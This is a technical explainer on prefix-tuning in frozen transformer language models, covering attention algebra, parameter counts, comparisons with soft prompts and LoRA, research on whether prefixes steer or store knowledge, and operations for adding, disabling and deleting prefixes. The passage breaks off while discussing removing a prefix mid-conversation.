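# Adding, Disabling and Removing Task-Specific Prefixes in a Frozen Language Model

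## What a prefix is and what stays frozen

Prefix-tuning adapts a pretrained language model to a task without changing its weights, the numbers it acquired in pretraining. Training produces a short sequence of vectors, called the prefix, that goes before the input and that the model attends to. Li and Liang (2021) proposed the method in *Prefix-Tuning* for turning data tables into sentences and summarising news articles.

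The standard approach at the time was fine-tuning, which continues to train all of the model's weights on examples of the task. Fine-tuning produces another full-sized model for each task, while prefix-tuning keeps one model and adds a small file per task. The operator can load, omit, replace or destroy that file without changing the model. How much control this gives the operator depends on what is stored in the file and what is stored in the model.

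### Inside a transformer layer

GPT-2, the model in Li and Liang's table-to-text experiments, is a transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design for machine translation. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector called an embedding for each one. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has two main parts. The attention part brings information from other positions in the text into the vector at a given position. The feed-forward part is a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the latest position into a probability for every token that could come next.

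Attention needs three vectors per position: a query, a key and a value. The layer makes them by multiplying the position's current vector by three learned matrices. To update position *i*, the layer takes the dot product of *i*'s query with the key at every position up to and including *i*, and divides each result by the square root of the key's length. A function called softmax converts these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

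$$
\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}
$$

Suppose that only two positions are in play and that their scores are 2 and 0. The weights come out at about 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is mostly the first position's value. (Real layers run several of these calculations in parallel, on shorter vectors, and join the results. Nothing below turns on that.)

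The sum stops at *i* because a text-generating transformer masks later positions. Later tokens therefore cannot change a token's keys and values once the model has computed them. A system that generates text one token at a time stores these keys and values in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them at every step. For each new token, the model computes one query, key and value per layer and compares the query with the keys already in the cache. The cache does not include old queries because later tokens don't use them. Earlier text therefore affects later tokens only through its cached keys and values.

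Training adjusts numbers to reduce the error in the model's predictions. It measures the error, calculates how a small change in each number would affect it (the gradient), and changes the numbers accordingly. Freezing a model's weights means leaving them out of that last step. The frozen weights are still used in the calculation, because the gradient has to pass back through them to reach the numbers being trained.

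### Trained vectors in place of computed ones

Li and Liang write $h_i$ for the activations at position *i*, meaning the keys and values at all layers strung together. In an ordinary transformer the model computes $h_i$ from the token at that position, $z_i$, and from the activations to its left. Prefix-tuning places some extra positions at the front and changes the rule for those positions only:

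$$
h_i=\begin{cases}P_\theta[i,:] & \text{if } i \text{ is a prefix position}\\ \mathrm{LM}_\phi(z_i,h_{<i}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the frozen weights, and $P_\theta$ is a table with one row per prefix position. Each entry in the table is a free parameter, so training can set it to any value. The frozen model computes everything else as usual.

A prefix is, in effect, a piece of key-value cache that was not computed from any text. Li and Liang speak of "virtual tokens", but a prefix position holds no token. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which uses prefixes to study what language models encode, explains that the model never computes activations for the prefix, so prefix positions need no queries, and training learns their keys and values directly.

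In the earlier example, two positions had scores of 2 and 0. If we put one prefix position in front of them whose key also scores 2, the attention weights become roughly 0.47 for the prefix position, 0.47 for the first token and 0.06 for the second. The prefix's value vector now makes up nearly half of the output. That output feeds the next layer, where it changes the queries, keys and values that the frozen matrices produce. The next layer also has its own trained prefix key and value, so the prefix's influence builds up through the layers while the model's own parameters stay the same.

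(Notation varies. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Prefix-tuning*, insert the trained vectors one step earlier, so that they pass through the frozen key and value matrices first. In their version too the prefix reaches the keys and values and never the queries.)

The training objective is nothing special. Take one of Li and Liang's examples, a table entry for Starbucks that lists it as a coffee shop, with the target sentence "Starbucks serves coffee." The procedure runs as follows:

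1. Put the current prefix in front of the table entry and the target sentence.
2. Run the frozen model and read off the probability it gives to each token of the target sentence, given everything before that token.
3. Add up the logarithms of those probabilities. Tokens of the table entry do not count towards the sum.
4. Send the gradient back through the frozen layers and change the prefix, and only the prefix, so that the sum goes up.

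Fine-tuning maximises the same sum. The two methods differ only in which numbers are allowed to move.

A prefix's starting values affect how well it performs. Li and Liang found that, with few training examples, a randomly initialised prefix performed poorly and erratically. They got much better results by running real words through the model and starting from the resulting activations, which are an ordinary key-value cache. Words related to the task, such as "summarization", worked slightly better than irrelevant ones such as "elephant", but even "elephant" beat random numbers.

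### The network that training throws away

When Li and Liang adjusted the table $P_\theta$ directly, training was unstable, and the results were slightly worse and very sensitive to the learning rate and starting values. They instead gave each prefix position a shorter vector, of 512 numbers in the table-to-text experiments, and used a feed-forward network to expand it into the full row of keys and values. Training adjusts the short vectors and the network together.

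The helper network is small compared with the language model but much larger than the prefix it produces. In GPT-2 Medium, each position's row in the prefix has 49,152 numbers, so even a single matrix that maps 512 numbers to one row has about 25 million entries, roughly a hundred times as many as a five-position prefix.

The network and the short vectors are needed only during training. The network's input is the learned short vectors, never the user's text, so its output is constant once training stops. The operator can then compute the prefix rows once, save them, and delete both the network and the short vectors without changing the model's behavior.

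*HyperTuning* (2022), which trains one model to write prefixes for another, reports the same instability, with directly optimised prefixes performing poorly in its experiments. It is less clear why generating the prefix through a network helps. Le and colleagues observe that the network derives each position's key and value from the same short vector, so training does not have to learn separately when a prefix position should receive attention (the key) and what it should then contribute (the value). They prove that this sharing reduces the number of examples needed to learn the prefix, but only for a simplified regression problem built on one output of one attention head. Their experiments on language and vision tasks also support the explanation, which is plausible but not established.

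### The size of one prefix

GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, and at each layer a position has a key of 1,024 numbers and a value of 1,024 numbers. One prefix position therefore takes

24 × 2 × 1,024 = 49,152 numbers,

and a prefix of five positions takes 245,760. Li and Liang report about 250,000 parameters for two of their table-to-text datasets: E2E, which consists of restaurant descriptions, and WebNLG, which covers a wider set of topics. Their appendix confirms the length, with five positions for each. (The main text mentions a default of ten, which would give the wrong answer here.) For DART, a larger and more varied dataset, the appendix lists ten positions. That makes 491,520 numbers, and the paper gives 500,000. The arithmetic holds up.

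The prefix's 245,760 numbers equal about 0.07 per cent of the 345 million parameters that Li and Liang count in GPT-2 Medium, which they round to 0.1 per cent. At two bytes per number, the file is about half a megabyte. Its size depends on the number of positions and the dimensions of the model, not on the amount of training data. E2E has about 50,000 examples and WebNLG 22,000, but their prefixes are the same size.

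Later papers give other figures. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) lists a prefix for the same model and the same restaurant data at 0.35 million parameters and marks the result as taken from earlier work. The most likely explanation is that someone applied the rounded 0.1 per cent to a model size of 354.92 million. The paper's general formula for this kind of method also counts one vector per layer and position, where Li and Liang store two, a key and a value. The discrepancies are harmless, but a comparison of "parameters per task" across papers can be off by a factor of two because of this difference in counting alone.

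### Prompts, soft prompts, LoRA adapters and fine-tuning

A written prompt is the most familiar way to steer a frozen model. It acts at the input, and the operator only has to store the text, but every position must hold a real token from the model's vocabulary. In 2021, Li and Liang found that GPT-2 and BART, the model they used for summaries, failed to follow plain instructions for their tasks, while the much larger GPT-3 followed them. Models now follow instructions routinely, but a written prompt can still only create cache entries that some string of real tokens would create.

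Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, train a soft prompt, which is a set of embeddings for a few extra positions at the input. The frozen model computes every later layer. For their largest model, a version of Google's T5 with 11 billion parameters, a five-position soft prompt has 20,480 numbers. They needed no helper network to stabilise training. Le and colleagues suggest this is partly because a soft prompt already makes both the key and the value from the same vector, so the two share parameters without a helper network.

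In a model that masks later positions, the user's text cannot affect a soft prompt placed before it, so the frozen model computes the same keys and values for that prompt every time. One could save those keys and values and load them as a prefix. But most prefixes cannot be produced from a soft prompt, which is why Li and Liang rank prefixes above soft prompts in expressive power, and soft prompts above written ones.

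Training vectors at every layer, rather than only at the embeddings, improved results in Li and Liang's test on restaurant descriptions. The full prefix scored 69.7 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human-written references, while training only the embeddings reached at best 62.2. Scale seems to close this gap on some tasks and not on others. Lester and colleagues found that soft prompts, which train only the embeddings, catch up with fine-tuning as models grow. But when Hu and colleagues tested GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on translating questions into database queries, the soft prompt reached 63.1 per cent accuracy and vectors trained at every layer reached 70.1. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, the two methods were within a point of each other.

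A LoRA adapter acts somewhere else altogether. It leaves the sequence alone and corrects the weight matrices. Where the frozen model multiplies an input *x* by a matrix $W_0$, the adapted model computes

$$
h = W_0x + BAx
$$

in which *B* and *A* are thin matrices whose product has the shape of $W_0$ but a much lower rank, often a single-digit number. Training starts with *B* at zero, so that the adapter at first does nothing, and then adjusts *A* and *B* while $W_0$ stays frozen. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices. A more recent definition, in *BaLoRA* (2026), puts a pair of thin matrices into every linear layer of the network. The operator stores *A* and *B* for each task, which for GPT-3 came to 35 megabytes against 350 gigabytes for a fine-tuned copy.

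Unlike a prefix, a LoRA adapter can be merged into the model's weights. The operator adds *BA* to $W_0$ once and runs the sum as an ordinary matrix, with no extra computation per query. The merged model is no longer the frozen model, though subtracting *BA* recovers the original weights. A prefix always remains a separate object in front of the input and takes up positions there, which Hu and colleagues consider a drawback.

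Full fine-tuning can change every weight and requires a complete copy of the model for each task. The comparison below is for GPT-2 Medium. The LoRA and fine-tuning figures are Hu and colleagues' counts, the range for written prompts is the one Lester and colleagues assume, and the soft-prompt figure is for five embeddings of 1,024 numbers each.

| Method | Where it acts | What the operator stores per task | Size |
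|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | Input text | The text | 500–2,000 token numbers |
| Soft prompt, five positions | Embedding layer | Five embeddings | 5,120 numbers |
| Prefix, five positions | Keys and values at every attention layer | Five rows of keys and values | 245,760 numbers |
| LoRA adapter | Weight matrices | *A* and *B* for each adapted matrix | About 350,000 numbers |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | The whole model | About 355 million numbers |

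### One model, many prefixes

Li and Liang argued that prefixes make a system modular as well as saving disk space. Because training a prefix doesn't change the language model, one copy of the model can support any number of tasks, and the operator can train each task's prefix independently.

Li and Liang's main example is personalisation, in which each user is a separate task with one prefix, trained only on that user's data. Training each module on its own data with no other module loaded is called isolated training. They claim that it lets an operator add or delete users by adding or deleting prefixes, "without cross-contamination", and suggest that this could scale to millions of users. The storage is at least conceivable, since a million five-position prefixes for GPT-2 Medium would take up about half a terabyte at two bytes per number, compared with almost 700 terabytes for a million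 fine-tuned copies.

Li and Liang also point out that prefixes allow one batch to mix queries from different users, because each query has its own user's prefix in front of it and the rest of the computation is the same for all. This makes serving more efficient, since hardware works best when it processes many queries in one batch. LoRA, which came later, can also handle mixed batches. Hu and colleagues note that a system can choose a different LoRA adapter for each query, provided that it keeps the adapters unmerged and accepts some delay. Li and Liang's claim that other lightweight methods cannot mix users in a batch is therefore no longer quite right.

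Li and Liang ran no experiment with users. Every prefix in their paper belongs to a dataset, and the case for one prefix per person rests on how the method works. It is a good argument, because if a user's examples influence only that user's prefix, no other user's prefix can contain information from them. But this condition has to hold throughout training, and an operator could easily break it by training one helper network on everybody's data to save effort. Each person's examples would then shape everyone else's prefix, and deleting the network afterwards would not undo that.

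## What a prefix can change in a frozen model

A frozen model that does a task badly may do it well after an operator trains a prefix for that task. The prefix may be drawing on an ability already in the weights, or training may have stored something in the prefix that the model lacked. The difference matters to the operator because deleting a prefix can remove only what the prefix holds.

### One attention layer with a prefix

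The attention formula shows what a prefix can do to a single layer. Write $e_{ij}$ for the exponentiated score of token *j* at position *i*, and $E_i$ for the sum of these scores over the input, so that the output without a prefix is $o_i=\frac{1}{E_i}\sum_{j\le i} e_{ij}v_j$. Now add prefix positions with trained keys $k'_s$ and values $v'_s$. Call their exponentiated scores $e'_{is}$ and the sum of those scores $E'_i$. Softmax divides everything by the new total:

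$$
\tilde o_i=\frac{\sum_{j\le i} e_{ij}v_j+\sum_s e'_{is}v'_s}{E_i+E'_i}
$$

The first sum in the numerator equals $E_i\,o_i$. If $\alpha_i=E'_i/(E_i+E'_i)$ stands for the prefix's share of the attention, the formula becomes

$$
\tilde o_i=(1-\alpha_i)\,o_i+\alpha_i\cdot\frac{1}{E'_i}\sum_s e'_{is}v'_s
$$

The new output is a weighted mix of the original output and an average of the prefix's value vectors.

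If two input tokens have exponentiated scores of 3 and 1, their attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Adding a prefix position with an exponentiated score of 4 raises the total from 4 to 8. The prefix gets a weight of 0.5, and the tokens' weights are halved to 0.375 and 0.125, so their ratio is still 3 to 1. No choice of prefix key or value can change that ratio, because the prefix affects the tokens' weights only through their common denominator.

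This is a real restriction when a task requires the layer to attend to different tokens. Suppose two tokens have the values 10 and 2, and the frozen layer gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so its output is 8. If the task needs the opposite weights, the output should be 4. A prefix with value 0 and a 0.5 share of the attention also gives 4, so it fits this input. If the two values are swapped while the keys and the query stay the same, the output should be 8, but the frozen layer gives 4 and the prefix reduces that to 2. One prefix would need a share of 2 to fit both inputs, and a share cannot exceed 1.

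### The argument that prefixes elicit skills

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, built a theory of prompting and prefix-tuning on this property. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A prefix adds keys and values to an attention layer and leaves the layer's matrices as they were.
2. It therefore cannot change the relative attention over the input. As *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* puts it, a prefix can only bias the layer's output. With a single prefix position, the added vector always points the same way, and only its size depends on the query.
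3. Full fine-tuning can change the matrices, and with them the relative attention. Prefix-tuning is therefore strictly less expressive, which Petrov and colleagues show to hold even when both methods train the same number of parameters.
4. Some new tasks require attention patterns that the frozen model does not have.
5. So a prefix can draw out skills that the model acquired in pretraining, but it may be unable to teach a task of that kind.

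The first two steps restate the algebra above, and the third adds what fine-tuning can do to the matrices. The fourth is surely true of some tasks, though nobody knows how many. The conclusion is more cautious than the way people tend to summarize it, since it includes the word "may" and covers only tasks that need new attention patterns. The argument is weakest where it moves from one layer to a whole model.

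If the keys of two tokens in a second layer are the single numbers 1.1 and 0, and the query is 1, the exponentiated scores are about 3 and 1, as before. Suppose a prefix in the first layer changes the vector from which the second layer computes its query, so that the query becomes −1. The scores become about 0.33 and 1, and the weights change from 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.25 and 0.75. The prefix has reversed the relative attention in the second layer without changing any matrix, so the restriction on a single layer does not apply to a stack of layers. The frozen matrices still limit what the prefix can do, because they determine how a shift in one layer affects the queries and keys in the next.

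Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) later asked, in *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator*, whether a prefix can change a model's behavior arbitrarily. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) reports that it can, since a transformer with a suitable prefix can approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function. One attention head is enough, and the required depth grows linearly with sequence length.

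This result is compatible with the 2023 paper. The earlier result applies to any frozen attention layer, while the later one establishes that prefixes are enough for some frozen transformers. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, describe universal-approximation results of this sort as results about specially designed transformers. Nobody designed GPT-2 or Llama to have that property, so an operator cannot infer from the theorem what a prefix can do to either model.

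The frozen weights can even be random. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that a single attention layer with random weights can approximate any function that does not change too abruptly, given the right soft prompt. The prompt is constructed so that attention reproduces the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a classical statistical method that predicts an output by averaging known outputs, giving more weight to those whose inputs are close to the query. The prompt therefore acts as a lookup table containing everything specific to the target function. This requires a longer prompt, larger numbers in it or a wider network.

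A prefix can act as a lookup table through the term in the attention formula that averages the prefix's values. With one prefix position, that average is the same vector for every query, but with thousands of positions, different queries can retrieve different values. The prefix can therefore store information even if the relative attention over the input never changes.

Ordinary training may not find such a prompt. *Probing via Prompting* trained prefixes for a randomly initialised GPT-2, and these prefixes did barely better than always guessing the most common label. On the pretrained GPT-2, the same method matched or beat the usual probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. Most of the prefixes' performance on those language tasks therefore depended on what GPT-2 had learned in pretraining.

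### The prefix's share of attention

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, tested whether prefixes shift attention patterns in larger language models. They trained a prefix for Llama 2 7B Chat, took the attention weights in the last layer, dropped the prefix positions and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one. Rescaling cancels the common factor $1-\alpha_i$, so any remaining difference from the frozen model is a change in relative attention that must come from earlier layers. The patterns differed clearly from the frozen model's. The test used one example from each of two datasets, so it shows that prefixes can shift relative attention but is weak evidence of how much they usually do.

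They also compared the internal vectors of Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, at its 18th layer, with and without each module. On their similarity scale, 1 means no change. A LoRA adapter scored 0.998, a 32-position prefix 0.824 and a 64-position prefix 0.796. So the prefix disturbed the model a good deal more than the LoRA adapter did. (Wang and colleagues interpret this measure in two ways. A larger shift counts as a sign of expressive power when their own method produces it, and as a possible reason for poor results when a prefix does.)

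Prefixes can move attention, but they often do badly on recent models, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the share $\alpha_i$. A prefix is in the same softmax as the input, so its influence depends on the input's length. Suppose that input tokens have an average exponentiated score of 2 and that one prefix position has a score of 4. With two input tokens, the prefix takes half of the attention. With 200 tokens, it takes 4/404, or about 1 per cent, and has almost no effect. Training could raise the prefix's score to 400, which would restore its half share at 200 tokens, but the same prefix would then take 99 per cent of the attention on a two-token input.

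Yu and colleagues prove something similar for hard prompts, which consist of real tokens. When a prompt is much shorter than the answer, it barely changes the average loss per token, because its effect fades as the answer grows. When it is much longer than the answer, the model gives an answer almost the same probability for any two queries with the same length and last token. Prompts whose length grows in proportion to the answer can avoid both problems, at least in some transformers. These theorems do not automatically apply to trained prefixes. Yu and colleagues distinguish soft prompts from hard ones, and training can give a prefix key a score that no real token would get. The example above suggests that such a score only moves the problem to a different input length.

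Wang and colleagues then compared prefix-tuning with LoRA adapters of rank 64, full fine-tuning and their own method, PrefixMemory-Tuning, which takes the prefix out of the softmax. It adds a term $\phi(q_i)^\top M$ to the otherwise unchanged attention output, where *M* is a trained matrix and $\phi$ is a fixed function of the query. The tasks were to label the emotion in a Reddit comment (28 classes), label the topic of a Wikipedia abstract (14 classes) and choose the answer to a question about dates (6 options). The researchers trained each method on one example per class. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

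| Method | Llama 2 7B: emotions | Llama 2 7B: topics | Llama 2 7B: dates | Qwen2.5 3B: emotions | Qwen2.5 3B: topics | Qwen2.5 3B: dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix, 32 positions | 5.6 | 61.3 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 82.0 | 52.0 |
| LoRA adapter | 36.2 | 90.1 | 67.4 | 26.8 | 89.5 | 61.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 32.7 | 92.6 | 38.8 | 37.8 | 94.4 | 67.4 |
| PrefixMemory-Tuning | 45.2 | 92.7 | 71.2 | 37.3 | 96.9 | 76.6 |

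The prefix came last in all six comparisons and trailed the LoRA adapter by 21 points on average. LoRA did about as well at rank 8 as at rank 64, with an eighth of the trained parameters, so the adapter's size does not explain its lead.

I would not read the table as a measurement of the trade-off, because the new method changes two things at once.

The modified method takes the prefix out of the softmax and also replaces a list of values with a more flexible trained matrix, so either change could account for the gain. The prefix's scores on Llama also look like a failure of training. Random guessing would get 3.6 per cent on emotions and 16.7 per cent on dates, so the prefix had learned almost nothing. Li and Liang had already found that randomly initialised prefixes behave erratically when there are few examples, and here there were only 6 to 28. The trade-off is real, since it follows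 from the formula, but how much of the gap it explains is still unknown.

### Predicting coin flips

It is hard to say what counts as a new skill for a large language model, because nobody has a full description of what its pretraining covered. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, avoided this problem by pretraining small networks on coin flips. Each training sequence had 100 flips of one coin, whose probability of heads was a random number between 0 and 1. The best possible predictor for such data is known. After *k* heads in *n* flips, it gives heads a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ on the next flip.

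The researchers then froze the network and trained prompts for a single coin with a bias of 0.2. A hard prompt here is a sequence of actual flips. After six flips with one head, the ideal predictor estimates the bias at 2/8, or 0.25, and the estimate is uncertain enough that every later flip still changes it. So an exhaustive search over all six-flip prompts found none that reached the best possible performance. A soft prompt of six trained vectors did reach it, by putting the network into an internal state that no six flips could produce and from which it still predicted sensibly.

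For the second target, half of the sequences came from a coin with bias 0.2 and half from a coin with bias 0.8. After ten heads in a row, the correct probability of another head is almost exactly 0.8, but the pretrained predictor gives 11/12, or about 0.92. Soft prompts with 6 or 25 vectors improved the predictions, but none reached the optimum. Full fine-tuning and LoRA both reached it on the transformer.

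The theory explains why by treating a prompt as evidence that updates an ideal predictor's beliefs. If the predictor starts with a uniform belief about the coin's bias, any sequence of flips leads to a belief with a single peak, but the two-coin task requires two peaks with nothing in between. A predictor pretrained on only those two coins could hold such a belief, so the limit depends on how well the target task matches the pretraining data. This is the best controlled evidence for the view that prompts select among things a model has already learned.

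Genewein and colleagues' theory covers hard prompts, and only their experiment extends the result to soft ones. Their transformer had one attention layer, and they inserted the trained vectors at the embeddings, which Li and Liang consider less expressive than using a full prefix. They also ran the experiment on an untrained transformer. Soft prompts brought it fairly close to the optimum on the two-coin task, although its predictions got much worse beyond the 50 flips used in tuning. Since an untrained network has no learned skill to elicit, the claim that prefixes only elicit existing skills is too strong even in this small setting.

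### Prefixes that store a document

Facts are a cleaner test than skills, because we can choose facts the model has never seen. In *Cartridges* (2025), Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues trained prefixes to stand in for long documents. To answer questions about a document, a model normally reads all of it into the key-value cache, which takes a lot of memory. A cartridge replaces that cache with a much smaller one whose keys and values are trained.

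The obvious way to train one is to have the model predict the document's text, word after word. That produced cartridges which reproduced the text almost perfectly with 107 times less memory than the ordinary cache. But the model could do little with them except recite, and it answered other kinds of question poorly. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore developed a procedure called self-study:

1. Cut a chunk of 512 to 4,096 tokens out of the document and put it in the frozen model's context.
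2. Prompt the model to write a message about the chunk. The prompts are generic and ask for a summary, a question, a practical use, a structured version of the information or something creative.
3. Have a second instance of the same model reply, also with the chunk in its context.
4. Take the chunk away, load the cartridge in its place and run the frozen model over the same conversation.
5. Adjust the cartridge so that the model's next-token probabilities come closer to those it gave with the chunk in view.

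If *Z* is the cartridge, $\tilde c$ the chunk and *x* the conversation, training minimises

$$
\sum_{(x,\tilde c)}\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(F(\cdot\mid \tilde c, x_{<i})\,\big\|\,F_Z(\cdot\mid x_{<i})\big)
$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The model *F* is the same on both sides, and only *Z* changes. The target contains more information than the text of the reply alone, because it includes the probability of every token that could have come next. On the translation test described below, matching these probabilities scored 8.6 points higher than predicting the text of the same conversations.

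Cartridges need no helper network if they start from real text. On LongHealth, a set of questions about patient records, accuracy was 29.9 per cent when cartridges started from random vectors, 51.3 per cent when they started from the keys and values of random tokens, and 55.3 per cent when they started from the opening of the document. Across the benchmarks, cartridges matched the quality the model achieved by reading the full document, with 38.6 times less memory on average. Training a cartridge of that quality for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took about half an hour on eight H100 processors.

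The patients in LongHealth are fictional, so unless the benchmark leaked into the pretraining data, a model can get their prescriptions only from the records. A cartridge that lets the model answer questions about them correctly must therefore contain that information, which is strong evidence that a prefix can store facts.

Kalamang has so little written material that a model can be expected to know hardly any of the language. One benchmark tests translation from Kalamang into English and supplies a textbook of 484,000 tokens. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model can read at most 128,000 tokens at once, but self-study works chunk by chunk, so the researchers could train a cartridge on the whole book. With the cartridge, the model scored 11.0 points higher than it did when reading roughly the first 130,000 tokens, as measured by chrF, which is based on how many short strings of characters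 a translation shares with a reference. It also matched its own performance when reading a 60,000-token version from which the benchmark's creators had removed everything irrelevant to translation.

In the everyday sense, the cartridge taught the model to translate Kalamang, but the cartridge was always trained to match the frozen model's own behavior with part of the textbook in context. It supplied the words and grammar, while the ability to apply a grammar book and write English came from the frozen weights. Nothing in the experiment suggests that self-study can teach a model a skill it lacks even with the relevant text in context.

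In *Learned Structure in CARTRIDGES*, Diaz (2025) investigated where cartridges store information. The values changed a lot during training and the keys hardly at all, with the values often rotating ten times as far. Diaz then replaced the keys in cartridges trained on LongHealth with keys from cartridges trained on other documents. Out of 200 questions, correct answers fell from 76 to 68 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 60 to 57 for Llama 3.2 3B and from 71 to 57 for Qwen3 4B. Guessing would get about 40. The values evidently hold most of the document-specific content, and the keys mainly control which queries reach it.

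The swap is a smaller change than it sounds, because the cartridges all started from the same text and their keys had barely changed since. Most of the runs were also much shorter than those in the original work. Diaz measured changes in the prefix's own keys and takes the results as support for Petrov and colleagues, but their theory is about a different quantity, the relative attention among the input tokens.

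Eyuboglu and colleagues also trained cartridges as LoRA adapters. At about 0.6 gigabytes, the prefix form scored 4.5 chrF points higher on Kalamang than an adapter of the same size. The difference was larger on MMLU, a general-knowledge test unrelated to the textbook. Accuracy fell from 54.7 to 45.3 per cent as the adapter grew from 0.15 to 1.06 gigabytes, but only from 54.7 to 54.3 per cent as the prefix grew from 0.15 to 0.96 gigabytes. A plausible reason is that an adapter changes the matrices for every input, whereas a prefix can take a small share of attention when a query does not match its keys.

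This reverses Wang and colleagues' ranking, but the two experiments differ greatly. Wang and colleagues trained 32 positions on a handful of labelled examples. Cartridges have between 128 and 8,192 positions in the main experiments, start from real text and train on a large supply of generated conversations. The LoRA adapters they are compared with are also far bigger than usual. Together the results favour LoRA for learning a classification task from very few examples and the prefix form for storing a long document, but show little beyond that.

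### Telling steering from storing

A prefix *steers* if the frozen model already contains what the behavior requires, so that the prefix only has to bring it out. A prefix *stores* if the behavior depends on information that reached the system through the prefix's training data and is not in the frozen weights. An operator can find out which applies, at least roughly, with three checks:

1. Run the frozen model without the prefix and try to get the behavior with instructions and examples that do not give away the answers. If this works, the prefix steers.
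2. Ask for details that pretraining could not have included, such as an invented patient's dosage. If the model gets them right only with the prefix loaded, the prefix stores them.
3. Train the same kind of prefix on a randomly initialised copy of the model. Whatever it achieves there owes nothing to pretraining. In *Probing via Prompting*, that was little more than the most common label.

Failing the first check proves less than passing it, because a model can have an ability that the prompts an operator tries don't bring out. In the coin experiments, no prompt of six real flips made the network give the best predictions for a single coin, but a soft prompt of the same length did, with the weights unchanged.

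Li and Liang's results stopped improving when the prefix was longer than about 10 positions for describing tables and 200 for summarising news. This also suggests that the prefix mostly selects a task and a style, because a prefix that stores a document needs enough positions to hold its contents.

Many prefixes both store new information and rely on abilities the frozen model already has. The Kalamang cartridge, for example, stores vocabulary and grammar but relies on the frozen model's general ability to translate. If an operator deletes the cartridge, the model loses the stored Kalamang but can still translate the language when given a few pages of the textbook.

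## Adding, updating and switching off a single prefix

A service built on prefixes has one frozen model, a store of prefix files, and a router, which is the rule or classifier that selects which prefix, if any, to load for a query. If the router selects a prefix, the system puts it in front of the query and runs the frozen model. Otherwise, the model runs on the query alone. In the simplest arrangement, the router loads at most one prefix at a time.

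### Four operations on the store

The operator changes what the service can do by editing the store and the router's list of entries.

| Operation | What the operator does | What stays the same | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | Trains a prefix, saves the file and gives the router an entry for it | Frozen model and all existing prefixes | Delete the new file |
| Updating | Replaces a prefix file with a newly trained version | Frozen model and all other prefixes | Restore the old version, if a copy exists |
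| Disabling | Blocks the router's entry and keeps the file | Frozen model and every file in the store | Unblock the entry |
| Deleting | Destroys the file and every copy of it, and removes the entry | Frozen model and all other prefixes | Train the prefix again |

Anyone who can access the file can still use a disabled prefix. To delete a prefix completely, the operator must also remove any copies in backups and in the memory of running servers. After an update, the old version still exists unless the operator deletes it.

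### Why editing one prefix leaves the others alone

Suppose that the store holds prefixes A and B, and that a query arrives for B. Under Li and Liang's rule for computing activations, those of the first token depend only on the frozen weights, the token and B's table of trained vectors, $P_B$. The second token's depend on those and on the second token, and so on to the end of the answer:

$$
p(y\mid q,\ \text{B loaded})=\prod_t p_\phi(y_t\mid P_B,\,q,\,y_{<t})
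$$

A's numbers do not appear anywhere in this calculation. The operator can retrain A, disable it or destroy it, and every possible answer keeps the probability it had under B. (On real hardware, rounding can vary slightly with how the server groups queries into batches, but that has nothing to do with what A contains.)

This guarantee applies only once the system has loaded B. A new prefix can still change which prefix a query gets. If the router picks the prefix with the closest description, a new prefix for hospital discharge letters may receive queries that used to go to the one for patient records. Users then get different answers even though B is unchanged. After adding a prefix, an operator should run a sample of old queries through the router again.

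The guarantee also doesn't cover how the operator trained B. If training started from a copy of A, B may carry some of A's content, and later edits to A will not remove it.

An empty prefix leaves the base model unchanged, because the prefix's share of attention is zero and every attention layer produces its original output. *PeekKV* (2026), which studies dropping entries from an ordinary key-value cache, proves that when an entry with attention weight $\alpha_j$ leaves the cache, each remaining weight $\alpha_i$ becomes $\alpha_i/(1-\alpha_j)$. In the earlier example, a prefix position had a weight of 0.5 and two tokens had 0.375 and 0.125. Removing the prefix divides the token weights by $1-0.5$, which restores the frozen layer's weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

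To switch off a prefix, the operator has to leave it out altogether. Zeroing a LoRA adapter switches it off, but a prefix overwritten with zeros still receives attention. A key of zeros gets a score of 0, and the exponential of 0 is 1. Next to two tokens with exponentiated scores of 3 and 1, the zeroed position gets a fifth of the attention, and since its value is also zero, the layer's output shrinks by a fifth.

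### Switching off a prefix in mid-conversation

The *PeekKV* lemma holds the query and the remaining keys fixed. In a live conversation the prefix has already affected them.

The earlier layer outputs 8 for some token without a prefix and 4 with one. With the prefix on, the next layer computes that token's key and value from the 4 and caches them. If the operator then removes the prefix's own entries from the cache, the token's stored key and value still derive from the 4, and every later token attends to them.

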